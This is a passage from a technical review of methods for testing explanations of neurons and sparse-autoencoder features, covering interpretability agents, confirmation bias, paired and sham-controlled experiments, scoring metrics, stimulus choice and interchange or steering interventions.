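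Revising an explanation can raise its predictive accuracy even without new tests. In *NeuronScope* (2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues had a model rewrite explanations of neurons using only the scores of earlier versions. Scores rose by about 0.05 to 0.10, similar to SAGE's average gain of 0.07, although the units and models differ. Writing new inputs seems to help mainly with finding where an explanation stops being true.

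### Confirming and discriminating tests

An agent may test only inputs that fit its hypothesis. The psychologist Peter Wason studied this habit in people in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tried 8, 10, 12. The rule was any three increasing numbers, so these triples also fit it and could not show that the guess was wrong.

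Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave a similar task to eleven language models. For every triple that fitted its current guess, a model proposed only 0.14 to 0.72 that didn't. Models that tried more triples that didn't fit their guess tended to find the rule more often.

The researchers then tried two prompts developed for people. With the first, the model proposes a triple that is opposite to the last one in some respect. With the second, it looks for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. Among the six models that reason before answering, average success rose from 42% to 56%. Among the other five, the first prompt raised it from about 19% to 25%, but the second lowered it to 13%. An instruction to look for counterexamples can therefore lower a weak model's success rate.

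These models are now old, and newer ones vary a lot. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) measured a confirmation effect of more than 40 percentage points in two GPT-5.6 models and no detectable effect in Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Those agents were searching for information, not running experiments on a network, so the ranking may not apply to such experiments.

As Jhaveri and colleagues point out, testing an input that fits a hypothesis can refute the hypothesis if it is broader than the truth. For example, "won't" fits the label "negative contractions", but testing it refuted that label. Wason's participants failed because their guesses were narrower than the truth, and only a triple outside the guess could show that.

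MAIA sometimes made the same mistake as those participants. In one case it generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more than any of the top images did. It then stopped testing and gave a label specific to that picture. The same subject on dry land might have activated the neuron just as strongly, but MAIA did not test this.

SAGE's design favors confirming tests, since each test text is supposed to activate the feature if the explanation is right. Such tests suit labels based on top texts, which are often too broad. SAGE is also prompted to give at least one hypothesis about what should leave the feature inactive, and it can request negative examples in a later review. But it tests each explanation on a separate text, so a test may not distinguish between two explanations that are still being considered.

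Another remedy is not to let the agent choose the inputs. The agent in *From Input to Output*, which also revises hypotheses about a feature's effect on the output, can put every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template such as "The {token}". This finds single-word triggers that nobody thought of, but it would miss features that need a longer context.

### Whether choosing the experiments helps

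SAGE uses activations on more texts than methods that label a unit from its top texts, and it chooses those extra texts based on earlier results. The extra data alone might produce much of its gain over those methods.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, compared an agent that experimented in rounds with a one-shot version. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, had to explain what individual components do in six tasks that human researchers had already analysed. Most of the components were attention heads, which move information between tokens. The agent ran about 14 experiments per component over four or five rounds. The one-shot version received a fixed set of results from the same kinds of experiment and wrote its answer in a single pass. The two versions did about equally well.

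Adaptive experiments may therefore add little, but the test had a flaw that could hide a difference. When the researchers asked Claude about one well-known task without giving it any data, it recited the published components and their roles. GPT-5, which judged the answers, showed signs of the same recall. To test how much the agents relied on memory, the researchers mixed scrambled values into the experimental results for this task. Accuracy fell substantially only when more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled. The experimental results evidently mattered, but below that level the agents could have been relying on memory or finding the pattern despite the noise.

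The published answers were not fully reliable either. Earlier researchers had labelled one component a "previous-token head", but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that noticed this and disagreed with the published label would lose points.

Memory of published descriptions should matter less for randomly chosen SAE features, because few people have written about them. To test whether SAGE's gain comes simply from having more data, researchers could give one explainer the texts SAGE chose and another the same number of texts chosen without looking at any results, each with their activations. If both explainers wrote equally good labels, the extra data would explain the gain, and a fixed batch of varied tests would work as well with less computation.

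### One model in several roles

GPT-5 fills every role in SAGE. It proposes the explanations, writes the tests, interprets the results and decides when the evidence is sufficient. The activations come from the network under study, so GPT-5 cannot invent them. This makes SAGE safer than a system where one model grades another's output. But an omission by GPT-5 can still affect every step. If it overlooks code as a possible trigger, for example, it will neither propose that explanation nor write a test that reveals it.

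MAIA partly addresses this by asking a fresh copy of GPT-4V to describe the highlighted parts of an image. The copy has no knowledge of earlier experiments, so they can't bias it towards a hypothesis, but it shares the original's weaknesses. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) calls it circular for one model family to both use and evaluate explanations, and plans to check its results with other families. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) has a model repeat an agent's experiments in a new session without seeing the original report, so that it cannot copy the conclusions. To test a unit's label, a different model could write the final test sentences from the label alone.

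### When to stop

SAGE's reviewer looks for at least two or three tests per explanation. If an explanation is right for 70% of the inputs it covers, three randomly chosen inputs will all pass 34% of the time, and ten will all pass about 3% of the time. To be 95% confident that an explanation holds for at least 90% of its inputs, an agent would need 29 passes in a row. These tests have to come after the last revision, because an agent that rewrites an explanation to fit each failure will end up with one that fits the tests it has already run.

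Most systems also limit the number of rounds. SAGE concludes after three reviews, regardless of the evidence. Liu and colleagues stopped at five rounds because scores had levelled off in a check on 20 neurons. The MAIA prompt in *AnyBottle* (2026) recommends one to three pictures or edits per experiment and includes instructions to finish "when confident" and to give a conclusion after 25 rounds.

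The human experts who used MAIA's tools needed a median of seven interactions per neuron, but up to 39 for the difficult ones. A low limit on interactions therefore ends testing too early for the units that need it most, and an agent that must return a label will guess one for them. Letting the agent answer "undecided" and list the hypotheses it has not ruled out would keep these guesses out of the results.

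## Controls, noise and unrepresentative stimuli

An agent can run dozens of tests on a unit and still mislabel it if all the tests share a fault. For example, an image editor that makes a dog's coat curly may also sharpen the whole picture, and testing more pictures from that editor would only repeat the fault. Careful experimenters make such errors too, because the fault is in the design of the tests.

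### Twenty edited photographs

Suppose a researcher suspects that a unit responds to curly coats. The researcher takes 20 photographs of smooth-coated dogs and uses an image editor to make each coat curly. As a control, the researcher also uses the editor to repaint the same area of each original photograph with a different smooth coat. The activations in the table are invented, and every row lists the photographs in the same order.

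| Version | Activations on the 20 photographs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 5, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 21, 23, 24, 26, 28, 30, 33, 38, 45 | 20 |
| Curls added | 7, 6, 14, 12, 10, 17, 16, 22, 17, 21, 24, 23, 31, 25, 31, 26, 33, 39, 39, 47 | 23 |
| Repainted smooth | 4, 7, 12, 12, 9, 15, 17, 19, 16, 21, 22, 24, 28, 23, 30, 27, 33, 37, 38, 46 | 22 |

Subtracting the first row from the second gives 20 edit effects: 4, 1, 6, 3, −1 and so on. Their mean is 3.0 and their standard deviation s is 2.66. The standard error, which estimates how much the mean would vary if the researcher repeated the experiment with other photographs, is

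standard error = s ÷ √n = 2.66 ÷ √20 = 0.59

The 95% confidence interval for the mean effect runs from 1.8 to 4.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the rise.

A researcher who ignored the pairing would compare the 20 original activations with the 20 edited ones as two separate groups. Their standard deviations are 11.10 and 11.17, and the standard error becomes

√(11.10² ÷ 20 + 11.17² ÷ 20) = 3.52

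The mean difference is still 3.0, but the interval now runs from −4.1 to 10.1, so the result looks like noise. The original activations range from 3 to 45 for reasons unrelated to curls, and the unpaired analysis counts all that variation as uncertainty about the edit's effect. Subtracting within pairs removes that variation. Without pairing, the researcher would need about 700 photographs in each group to get a standard error of 0.59.

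The gain depends on the correlation r between a photograph's activations before and after the edit, because

s² = s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups. In this example r is 0.97. If the editor changed each picture so much that r fell to zero, pairing would gain nothing. Pictures generated from scratch have no partner at all, so tests that use them usually need more images to detect an effect of the same size.

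### Sham edits and double rewrites

Pairing removes differences between photographs, but not the side effects of editing. The "repainted smooth" row measures those side effects with a sham edit, which changes the picture about as much as the real edit but leaves the concept unchanged. In the invented data, repainting alone raises activation by 2.0 on average. The researcher finds the effect of the curls by calculating the difference between the second and third rows, again for each photograph.

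| Comparison | Mean difference | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curls added − original, paired | 3.0 | 0.59 | 1.8 to 4.2 |
| Curls added − original, unpaired | 3.0 | 3.52 | −4.1 to 10.1 |
| Repainted smooth − original, paired | 2.0 | 0.46 | 1.0 to 3.0 |
| Curls added − repainted smooth, paired | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.4 to 1.6 |

The unit does seem to respond to curls, but two thirds of the apparent effect came from the editing.

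For text, a sham edit changes the same number of words at the same positions as the real edit but uses unrelated words. The insertion test by Ma and colleagues lacks this control. Two edits that change the same number of words or pixels may still disturb the network by different amounts, so it helps to measure how far each kind of edit moves the activations in an early layer.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, cancel side effects without designing a sham. They study reward models, which score a language model's replies, and measure how a property such as length or sentiment changes the score. GPT-4o rewrites each reply to change the property, but it also corrects typos that nobody asked it to correct. The researchers therefore have it rewrite the rewrite back to the original property, then compare the two rewrites:

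effect = score of the second rewrite − score of the first rewrite

for replies that had the property to begin with, and the reverse for those that lacked it.

One test estimated how starting a film review with a vowel affects its score. The effect should be zero. A review full of typos that began with "It" scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite, which began with "It" again, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite (the single-rewrite estimate) suggests that the vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, while comparing the two rewrites (the double-rewrite estimate) gives zero. As the researchers added more typos to the reviews that start with a vowel, the single-rewrite estimate drifted further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

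The method should also work for units, since an activation is a single number computed from a text, though Reber and colleagues tested only models that score text. It assumes that the side effects of a rewrite don't depend on its direction, and that they add to the score without interacting with the property. ReLU can break the second assumption by setting both activations to zero, so reading the value before ReLU is safer.

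### Inputs that lack the concept

An image generator may ignore part of its prompt, and a language model asked for a sentence about backtracking may write one without any. Suppose a share q of the test inputs really contain the concept, and the unit responds to a share S of those and a share F of the others. The measured response rate is then

qS + (1 − q)F

Suppose 70% of the generated pictures match their prompt (q = 0.7), and the unit responds to 90% of the pictures that match (S = 0.9) and 1% of those that don't (F = 0.01). It will then respond to about 63% of all the pictures. Someone who assumed that every picture matched its prompt would underestimate the unit's sensitivity by nearly a third.

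Experimenters should check that each input meant to contain the concept does, and drop those that don't. A parser can do this for code, but pictures and ordinary sentences need a person or another model. That checker should work without seeing the activations, as Cammarata did, because dropping pictures on the grounds that the unit stayed inactive could make any label pass. The checker should also examine the control inputs, since some may contain the concept by accident.

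Dropping inputs can narrow the test. If the generator draws curly dogs well and curly cats badly, nearly all the remaining pictures will be of dogs, and the result will apply only to dogs. Reber and colleagues recommend reading the rewrites and clarifying the instructions until the model changes the intended property, so that fewer inputs have to be dropped.

### The choice of threshold

Many tests count how often a unit is active, and the count depends on what "active" means. The invented photographs give four different answers.

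| Threshold for "active" | Originals above it | Photographs with curls added above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 16 | 17 |
| 20 | 9 | 12 |
| 30 | 3 | 6 |

Adding curls doubles the number of photographs that activate the unit when the threshold is 30, but has no effect when the threshold is 0, as in the test by Huang and colleagues. A researcher who tries several thresholds and reports only one can therefore choose the conclusion.

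One safeguard is to set the threshold from separate data before running the test. Ji and colleagues set it at the value that a neuron exceeds on 1% of ordinary photographs. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise count a fixed share of inputs, those with the highest activations, as active. They chose the share that worked best on a random 5% of the units and reported results on the other 95%. When the threshold has no obvious value, reporting results at several thresholds is more informative than defending one.

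Neither the mean edit effect nor the correlation between activations and the presence of the concept needs a threshold. Oikarinen and colleagues compared scoring methods on units whose correct concept they knew. They measured how consistently each method ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones, with 1 being a perfect score. Correlation averaged 0.88, while F1, which needs a threshold, averaged 0.81. The researchers think that reducing activations to "active" and "inactive" discards useful information, and that no single threshold suits every unit. Most of these units were in final layers, so the methods might compare differently on hidden units.

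### How many stimuli

Halving the standard error takes four times as many stimuli. For paired data, a rough guide to the number of pairs needed is

n ≈ (2.8 × s ÷ δ)²

where δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level if the true effect is δ. With s = 2.66, as in the invented example, detecting an effect of 1 takes about 55 pairs. The researcher needs an estimate of s first, and a small pilot can supply one.

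The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Twenty edits of a single photograph are not independent, because they all share the same dog's pose, lighting and background. They can give a tiny standard error even if the result holds only for that photograph. The same problem can go unnoticed in test sentences when a language model writes 20 variations on one template.

### Calibrated concept profiles

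Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, describes an unusually explicit design for text, which records every choice about the stimuli and measures how much many of those choices matter. The units are the 147,456 feed-forward neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. The concepts are 188 constructs of the programming language Python, such as the `for` loop and the built-in function `len`. A program writes three sets of prompts:

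- Set A contains the construct in its role, such as a working loop that begins `for x in range(n):`.
- Set B contains the same token outside that role, such as the word "for" in a comment, a string or part of a name. Where the token has a second grammatical role, some of the prompts use it in that role.
- Set C is ordinary code, which the program generates without regard to any construct.

Sets A and B each have 720 prompts per construct. Set A combines eight basic shapes of the construct, called cores, with 90 different surroundings. Names, nesting and neighbouring statements appear at rates that Wilam measured in 253,398 public Python files. The program logs every choice.

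The model reads a prompt, and Wilam records each neuron's activation x at the first token of the construct. Raw activations are hard to compare, since one neuron may vary by tenths and another by tens. Set C provides a common scale:

z = (x − μ₀) ÷ σ₀

profile entry = mean of z over set A − mean of z over set B

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on set C at the same kind of position. Wilam distinguishes 20 kinds of position, by token type and fifth of the prompt, because neurons behave differently at keywords than at variable names. Suppose a neuron has a σ₀ of 0.5, and its mean activation is 4.2 on real loops and 3.4 on the word "for" elsewhere. If all these positions are of one kind, the entry is (4.2 − 3.4) ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, so the neuron's mean activation is 1.6σ₀ higher on real loops than on the word elsewhere.

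To measure noise, Wilam generates a second version of sets A and B with the same cores in new surroundings and calculates the profile again. The distance between the two profiles is

d = √(2(1 − cos))

where cos, the cosine similarity, is 1 if the profiles have the same pattern across neurons. Its median over the 188 constructs was 0.986, which gives a distance of about 0.17. This distance is the noise unit. A change in a construct's profile counts as large only if it is well above 1 in these units.

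Both draws use the same eight cores, so the disagreement between them does not reflect variation between cores, just as 20 edits of one dog photograph do not reflect variation between dogs. Wilam therefore calculates confidence intervals by resampling the cores. Eight is a small number to resample, and the intervals for 33 constructs were too narrow by a factor of more than 1.5.

#### The checks that must pass

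The design has nine checks. Seven measure how far a profile depends on matters such as prompt length. The other two must pass before anyone interprets a profile:

- Scrambled labels. A program shuffles which prompts belong to set A and which to set B, then recalculates the profile.
- Split halves. It calculates a "profile" from two halves of the same set.

Neither calculation contains a real difference between the sets, so the results show how large a profile can get by chance. To pass, the real profile has to be larger than 95% of these chance profiles. Both checks need the activations for each prompt, which Wilam stored for only 31 of the 188 constructs, so nobody has run them on the other 157. All 31 passed both checks, and the smallest profile was 6.0 times the required size.

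Nineteen of the 188 constructs failed a separate, earlier requirement that the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, produce the same first token in at least 80% of the prompts in sets A and B. The tokenizer often merges a symbol such as a plus sign with the characters next to it, so most of the failures involve operators and brackets. For these constructs, subtracting set B would not remove the effect of the token, because the token differs between the sets.

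Passing the two compulsory checks is weaker evidence than the large margins suggest, because any consistent difference between sets A and B, even one unrelated to the construct, will produce a profile larger than the scrambled ones. The `with` statement passed both checks, although certain neighbouring statements were more common in one set than in the other. Correcting for this imbalance moved its profile by 5.5 noise units. Wilam had planned to keep such differences below 15 percentage points, but for the eight compound statements where the problem can arise, the largest difference for each was between 19 and 68 points. A separate check revealed these imbalances, and Wilam reports them as a limit on what the profiles of those statements mean.

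Most readings don't need all 720 prompts. For the median construct, a profile from 56 prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the profile from all 720. That figure compares patterns across many neurons, so the value for a single neuron could still be noisy.

The second draw also shows how much of a mismatch between two groups of neurons is noise. Wilam compared the 5% of neurons with the largest entries for the word `for` in a loop with the top 5% for the same word in a comprehension, a one-line expression that builds a list. The two groups overlapped by about a quarter. Unrelated groups would overlap by 5%, and groups from two draws for the same loop overlap by 87%, so the neurons clearly distinguish the two roles of the word.

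### Scores that miss a narrow or a broad label

Even good stimuli can lead to a wrong conclusion if the score ignores the kind of error in the label. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores for this. They started from the correct concept for a unit, with a list of which inputs contain it, and spoiled the list in two ways:

- In the missing-labels check, they removed the concept label from a random half of the inputs that had it. This imitates an explanation that is too narrow.
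- In the extra-labels check, they added the label to random other inputs until the number had doubled. This imitates an explanation that is too broad.

A sound score should fall in both cases. The researchers required it to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units. They ran the checks on real vision and language units and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. The table shows results for the real units, with sensitivity and selectivity as defined earlier.

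| Score | Units where it noticed missing labels | Units where it noticed extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 46% | 100% |
| Selectivity | 99% | 0% |
| AUC, as Kopf and colleagues use it | 53% | 100% |
| MAD | 60% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Correlation on half top and half random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation on random inputs | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| Overlap (inputs with both ÷ inputs with either) | 94% | 100% |

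Sensitivity fell on 46% of units in the missing-labels check, about the 50% expected by chance, because removing labels at random leaves the share of labelled inputs that activate the unit the same on average. In the simulated units, sensitivity never fell. Selectivity has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't take into account inputs that leave the unit inactive.

Five scores passed: correlation on random inputs, F1, overlap, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Cosine similarity has another weakness, which is that it changes when a constant is added to all of a unit's activations. Correlation failed when half of the inputs came from the unit's top-activating examples, as in the scoring by Bills and colleagues. Using so many active inputs makes correlation behave more like selectivity, which would help explain why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in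 explanations with high scores.

Most of the failures occur because real concepts are rare. Suppose a unit responds to exactly the 100 inputs out of a million that contain a concept. A label that also covers 100 wrong inputs has an accuracy of 0.9999, practically the same as the correct label, because accuracy counts the 999,800 inputs that both labels correctly exclude. F1 ignores those inputs and falls from 1 to 0.67. When concepts covered more than 10% of inputs, the extra labels noticeably changed every score except selectivity, but SAE features are usually active on far fewer inputs.

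Generated stimuli make narrow labels especially hard to detect. A test that uses generated pictures of poodles usually treats ordinary photographs as containing no poodles, although some do. A score that drops when labels are missing would therefore penalise a correct explanation, so most tests with generated inputs use scores that don't. To avoid this problem, Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring sensitivity on generated inputs and selectivity on real ones, then combining the two into F1, as Huang and colleagues do. Alternatively, another model can label every input in the test, including the ordinary photographs.

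The checks can rule out a score but can't prove it sound. They also corrupt labels at random, whereas real explanations tend to be wrong in systematic ways, such as giving "animal" instead of "dog". The researchers repeated the extra-labels check with broader categories like this and got almost the same results.

### Artificial or natural stimuli

Drawn curves, generated pictures and computer-written code let experimenters separate properties that usually occur together, but a network may never encounter anything like them in normal use. Neuroscientists have argued about this trade-off for decades, and *Nature Neuroscience* published articles on both sides in its December 2005 issue.

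*In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) defends artificial stimuli because many properties of natural images are correlated, so when a neuron responds to an image, it is hard to tell which property was responsible. Statistical corrections can help, but they require assumptions about how the neuron works, which is what the experiment is supposed to discover. If a model fails on natural images, testing it on more of them won't show what it lacks. The paper lists five ways the early model of V1 neurons fell short, all of which researchers found with simple stimuli such as bars and gratings.

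*Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* describes an attempt to find the spatial scale at which certain retinal cells combine light nonlinearly. The analysis found no best scale with natural movies, because they consist mostly of coarse structure and blurring the fine detail hardly changed them. Blurring did make a difference with white noise, which has plenty of fine detail.

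Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, argue for using natural stimuli. The field aims to understand how the brain processes what an animal encounters in its environment, and they ask whether simple stimuli are enough for that. Victor (2026), in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, adds a practical argument. A neuron deep in the visual system may respond to very few of all possible images, and random patterns will almost never include one of them, so natural images are a quicker way to find them. The AlexNet units that stayed inactive on all the V4 shapes pose a similar problem.

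A stimulus can also activate a unit strongly through a pathway that natural images rarely use. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built an extreme example by adding a few connected units to InceptionV1. One of them responds to feathers in photographs, but the image that optimisation produces for it shows a doughnut. The circuit first detects whether the input is a photograph or an optimised image, then passes on the signal from either the feather unit or the doughnut unit. Altering every final-layer unit in this way reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

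Because most networks have not been tampered with, Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary InceptionV1. They optimised an image for each category and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is typical of two photographs from the same category and 0 is typical of photographs from different categories. Through the first two thirds of the network, the similarity between optimised images and photographs of the same category was close to 0, so an image optimised for "cat" was processed about as differently from photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. They recommend using such images to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them.

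*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) notes that optimised images almost always activate units about ten times as strongly as natural ones. When the researchers stopped the optimisation early to match natural activations, the images looked no more natural and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

These results concern optimised images, and it is unclear how far they apply to drawings. The 24-standard-deviation responses of 3b:379 are a reason for caution. But a drawing of an arc is meant to share almost nothing with a photograph except the arc, so low similarity across a whole layer would not by itself invalidate the drawing as a test. A fairer check would compare which earlier neurons excite 3b:379 in response to drawn and photographed curves. If the same line detectors excite it in both cases, the drawing activates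 it through its normal inputs.

Wilam's prompts are a compromise that puts artificial code in surroundings with realistic frequencies. Changing the mixture of surroundings moved the median profile by more than two noise units, so the frequencies matter. The combinations are less realistic. For example, one loop runs over `closing_brace_pos_store.closing_brace_pos` just after a line with names that refer to coupons and a student view. Wilam has not measured whether the neurons respond the same way to real code.

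Advocates of natural and artificial stimuli disagree less than the debate suggests. Rust and Movshon accept that natural images may be the best or only way to start studying a neuron with complex, unknown properties. They also want natural images as the final test of any model, but they reject building the model from them. A researcher applying their sequence to a network unit would form a hypothesis from the inputs that activate the unit most strongly, use artificial stimuli to separate the confounds, and then predict the unit's activations on randomly chosen natural inputs.

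Some evidence suggests that artificial stimuli can reveal computations that matter for natural input. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* describes a network trained only on neural responses to natural movies. When shown moving bars and flickering lights, the network reproduced the tuning that earlier experiments had measured with such stimuli.

Intermediate stimuli can show where the two kinds of test start to give different results. The 284 images in *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* include natural scenes, line drawings of the same scenes, and versions with less and less contrast or spatial structure. A similar series for 3b:379 could go from a photograph of a plate to a line drawing of it, then to part of the drawn rim alone. If the neuron prefers the same orientation at every stage, the drawn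 curves are probably a fair test of how it behaves on photographs. If its preference changes at one stage, the experimenter can next vary what that stage removed.

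## Whether a unit that passes input tests is used by the model

The tests so far change the input and measure the unit's activation. A unit can pass them all and still make no difference to the model's output. For example, researchers rebuilt the curve neurons by hand. Their work shows how InceptionV1 could compute the neurons' activations, but later layers might give those activations no weight. To find out whether a model uses a unit, an experimenter has to change the unit's activation and measure what happens to the output.

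Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a small example of a unit that a model doesn't use. Two units always have the same activation, and the model's output equals the activation of the second. The first unit predicts the output perfectly, but setting it to a new value leaves the output unchanged. No tuning curve or input edit can distinguish the two units, because they differ only in their effect on later calculations.

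### Swapping an activation between two inputs

After testing GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons on new sentences, Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 XL uses those neurons for the concepts in the explanations. They used interchange interventions, in which the model processes one input (the base) while a unit takes the value it has on another input (the source). Their example is the prompt "The year after Y is", which the model completes with the next year.

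1. Run the source, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the base, "The year after 2023 is", but set the neuron to the recorded value. The model computes everything else as usual.
3. Check whether the output has changed to the source's answer.

The activations in this table are invented.

| Run | Neuron's activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Source (2000) | 1.2 | 2001 |
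| Base (2023) | 4.7 | 2024 |
| Base with the source's activation | 1.2 | 2001 if the neuron carries the year, 2024 if it doesn't |

The researchers repeat the swap on many pairs and calculate

interchange intervention accuracy = (pairs that give the expected output after the swap) ÷ (all pairs)

The expected output after a swap can differ from both the base's answer and the source's. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has an example with "17+25=" as the base and "30+47=" as the source. Suppose the hypothesis is that a unit represents only whether the last digits carry a 1 into the tens. They do in the base (7 + 5) but not in the source (0 + 7), so replacing the unit's value in the base with its value from the source should remove the carry and change the answer from 42 to 32. *PLOT* (2026) covers such cases by taking the expected output from the same swap in a simple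 model of the hypothesis.

### Twelve tasks for GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues chose six concepts that cover 27% of GPT-4's explanations and wrote two tasks for each.

| Concept | Share of explanations | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Convert miles to kilometres | Compare two years |
| Verbs | 9% | Form the past tense | Tell whether a verb takes an object |
| Locations | 4% | Name a country's capital | Name a landmark's city |
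| People's names | 1% | Choose "he" or "she" | Name the state someone governed |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Choose the verb's tense | Name the next day of the week |
| Plurals | 0.1% | Choose "was" or "were" | Choose the matching pronoun |

For each task, they filled a template with at least 30 words or phrases, checked that the model answered correctly, and paired the prompts at random to get 256 base–source pairs. In the first 24 layers, they swapped activations at the tokens that express the concept, and in later layers, at the last token of the prompt.

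They also swapped groups of neurons, from the top 1% of a ranking to all of them. One ranking used GPT-4's explanations and their scores. A second used correlation and ranked highest the neurons that activated strongly on the concept's tokens and weakly on other tokens. A third was random.

Correlation was a far better way to choose which neurons to edit than GPT-4's explanations or random selection. Choosing by the explanations worked about as well as choosing at random, except on numbers, where it worked better than random but still far worse than correlation.

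This comparison is somewhat unfair to the explanations. Only 0.1% of them concern plurals, or about 6 of the 6,400 neurons in an average layer, so most of the top 1% (64 neurons) must have explanations about something else. Numbers are the most common concept, and the only one where the explanations helped. But explanations about verbs are also common (9%) and did no better than chance, so scarcity explains at most part of the poor results. The correlation ranking also had an advantage because it used activations on the test prompts themselves.

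Swapping every neuron in a layer changed the output on all the tasks, most strongly in the first layer. In middle and later layers, the researchers had to swap several consecutive layers together to see an effect. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation, still 1,280 neurons, accounted for 80% of the effect. The researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

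### What a failed swap leaves open

A neuron can contribute to an answer without being able to change it alone. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 point to the model's preference for "2024" over "2001", so that "2024" leads by 10. Swapping one neuron turns its +1 into −1 and reduces the lead to 8, so the output stays the same. It would take six such swaps to make the model prefer "2001". Each neuron has an interchange intervention accuracy of zero, although the ten together determine the answer. Measuring the change in the lead would show each neuron's contribution, and *MIB* uses a similar measure for one of its tasks.

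Redundancy causes the same problem for ablation, which removes a unit's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average. *Many Are My Names* (2026) therefore prefers steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations. Steering can reveal an effect even if other features also produce it, but it may push the model into states that never occur in normal use. Swaps can mislead in this way too. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) cites a case in which swapping activity along one direction changed the output, even though the unmodified model doesn't use that direction.

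The choice of pairs also matters. A neuron that responds equally to every year has about the same activation on "2000" and "2023", so swapping it between these prompts does nothing. The model might still use the neuron to recognise that the prompt contains a year, which swaps between "2023" and "college" could test. Huang and colleagues mention "college" as a possible filler for the template, but drew their test pairs only from words and phrases that fit the concept.

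Testing a neuron on two tasks per concept may also miss what it does. The researchers regard success on one task as strong evidence for an explanation, while each failure only reduces confidence in it. For example, a neuron that responds to years could affect how the model writes a bibliography but play no part in counting forward by one.

Later work found much smaller groups of neurons that control behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb form, such as "have" or "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate each neuron's effect on the model's preference for the correct verb. They then kept the neurons with the largest effects, set all the others to their average activations, and calculated

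faithfulness = (preference with the kept neurons − preference with none) ÷ (preference in the full model − preference with none)

On held-out sentences, about 200 neurons brought this measure close to 1, counting a neuron separately at each position in the text. The model and tasks differ from those of Huang and colleagues, but part of the improvement probably comes from choosing neurons by their effect on the output instead of by their activations. The result fits the idea that a few hundred neurons each contribute a little to the output.

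### Amplifying supposed reasoning features

Ma and colleagues, who found no single SAE feature that tracks reasoning, also ran a small steering test on three features in layer 22 of the larger Gemma 3 model, the ones that best separated mathematical reasoning from ordinary text. For each feature, they added its direction to the layer's activations, scaled to twice the feature's highest activation on the reasoning text. They then measured accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

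| Benchmark | No feature amplified | Feature 0 amplified | Feature 578 amplified | Feature 1053 amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7% | 10.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| GPQA | 37.9% | 20.2% | 33.3% | 13.6% |

The researchers give the test little weight because higher accuracy would not have shown that a feature represents reasoning. Earlier work had raised scores on these benchmarks with simple changes to wording. Amplifying a feature that detects "wait" could make the model write "wait" more often, which might change its answers even if the feature represents only the word.

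Lower accuracy is just as hard to interpret. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%, and amplifying two of the features left the model below that. The amplification may have damaged the model's writing so much that it often gave no usable answer. Adding random directions of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from disruption alone. The AIME figures are consistent with a set of 30 problems, in which case the fall from 26.7% to 20.0% is a difference of two problems.

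### Ranking features by activation and by effect

Researchers often choose an SAE feature because its activation correlates with a behaviour, then steer or ablate the feature to change that behaviour. Guo and colleagues tested how well the correlation predicts the effect of these interventions, using four language models with one SAE each and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and adding numbers.

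They compared two predictions of what an intervention will do to the probability of the correct answer. One comes from activations. The researchers fit a straight line to the answer's log-probability (the logarithm of its probability) against the feature's score at the last token, and the line's slope predicts the effect of raising that score. The other comes from the model's gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each number in the layer changes:

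attribution = average over prompts of (change to the layer's activations · gradient)

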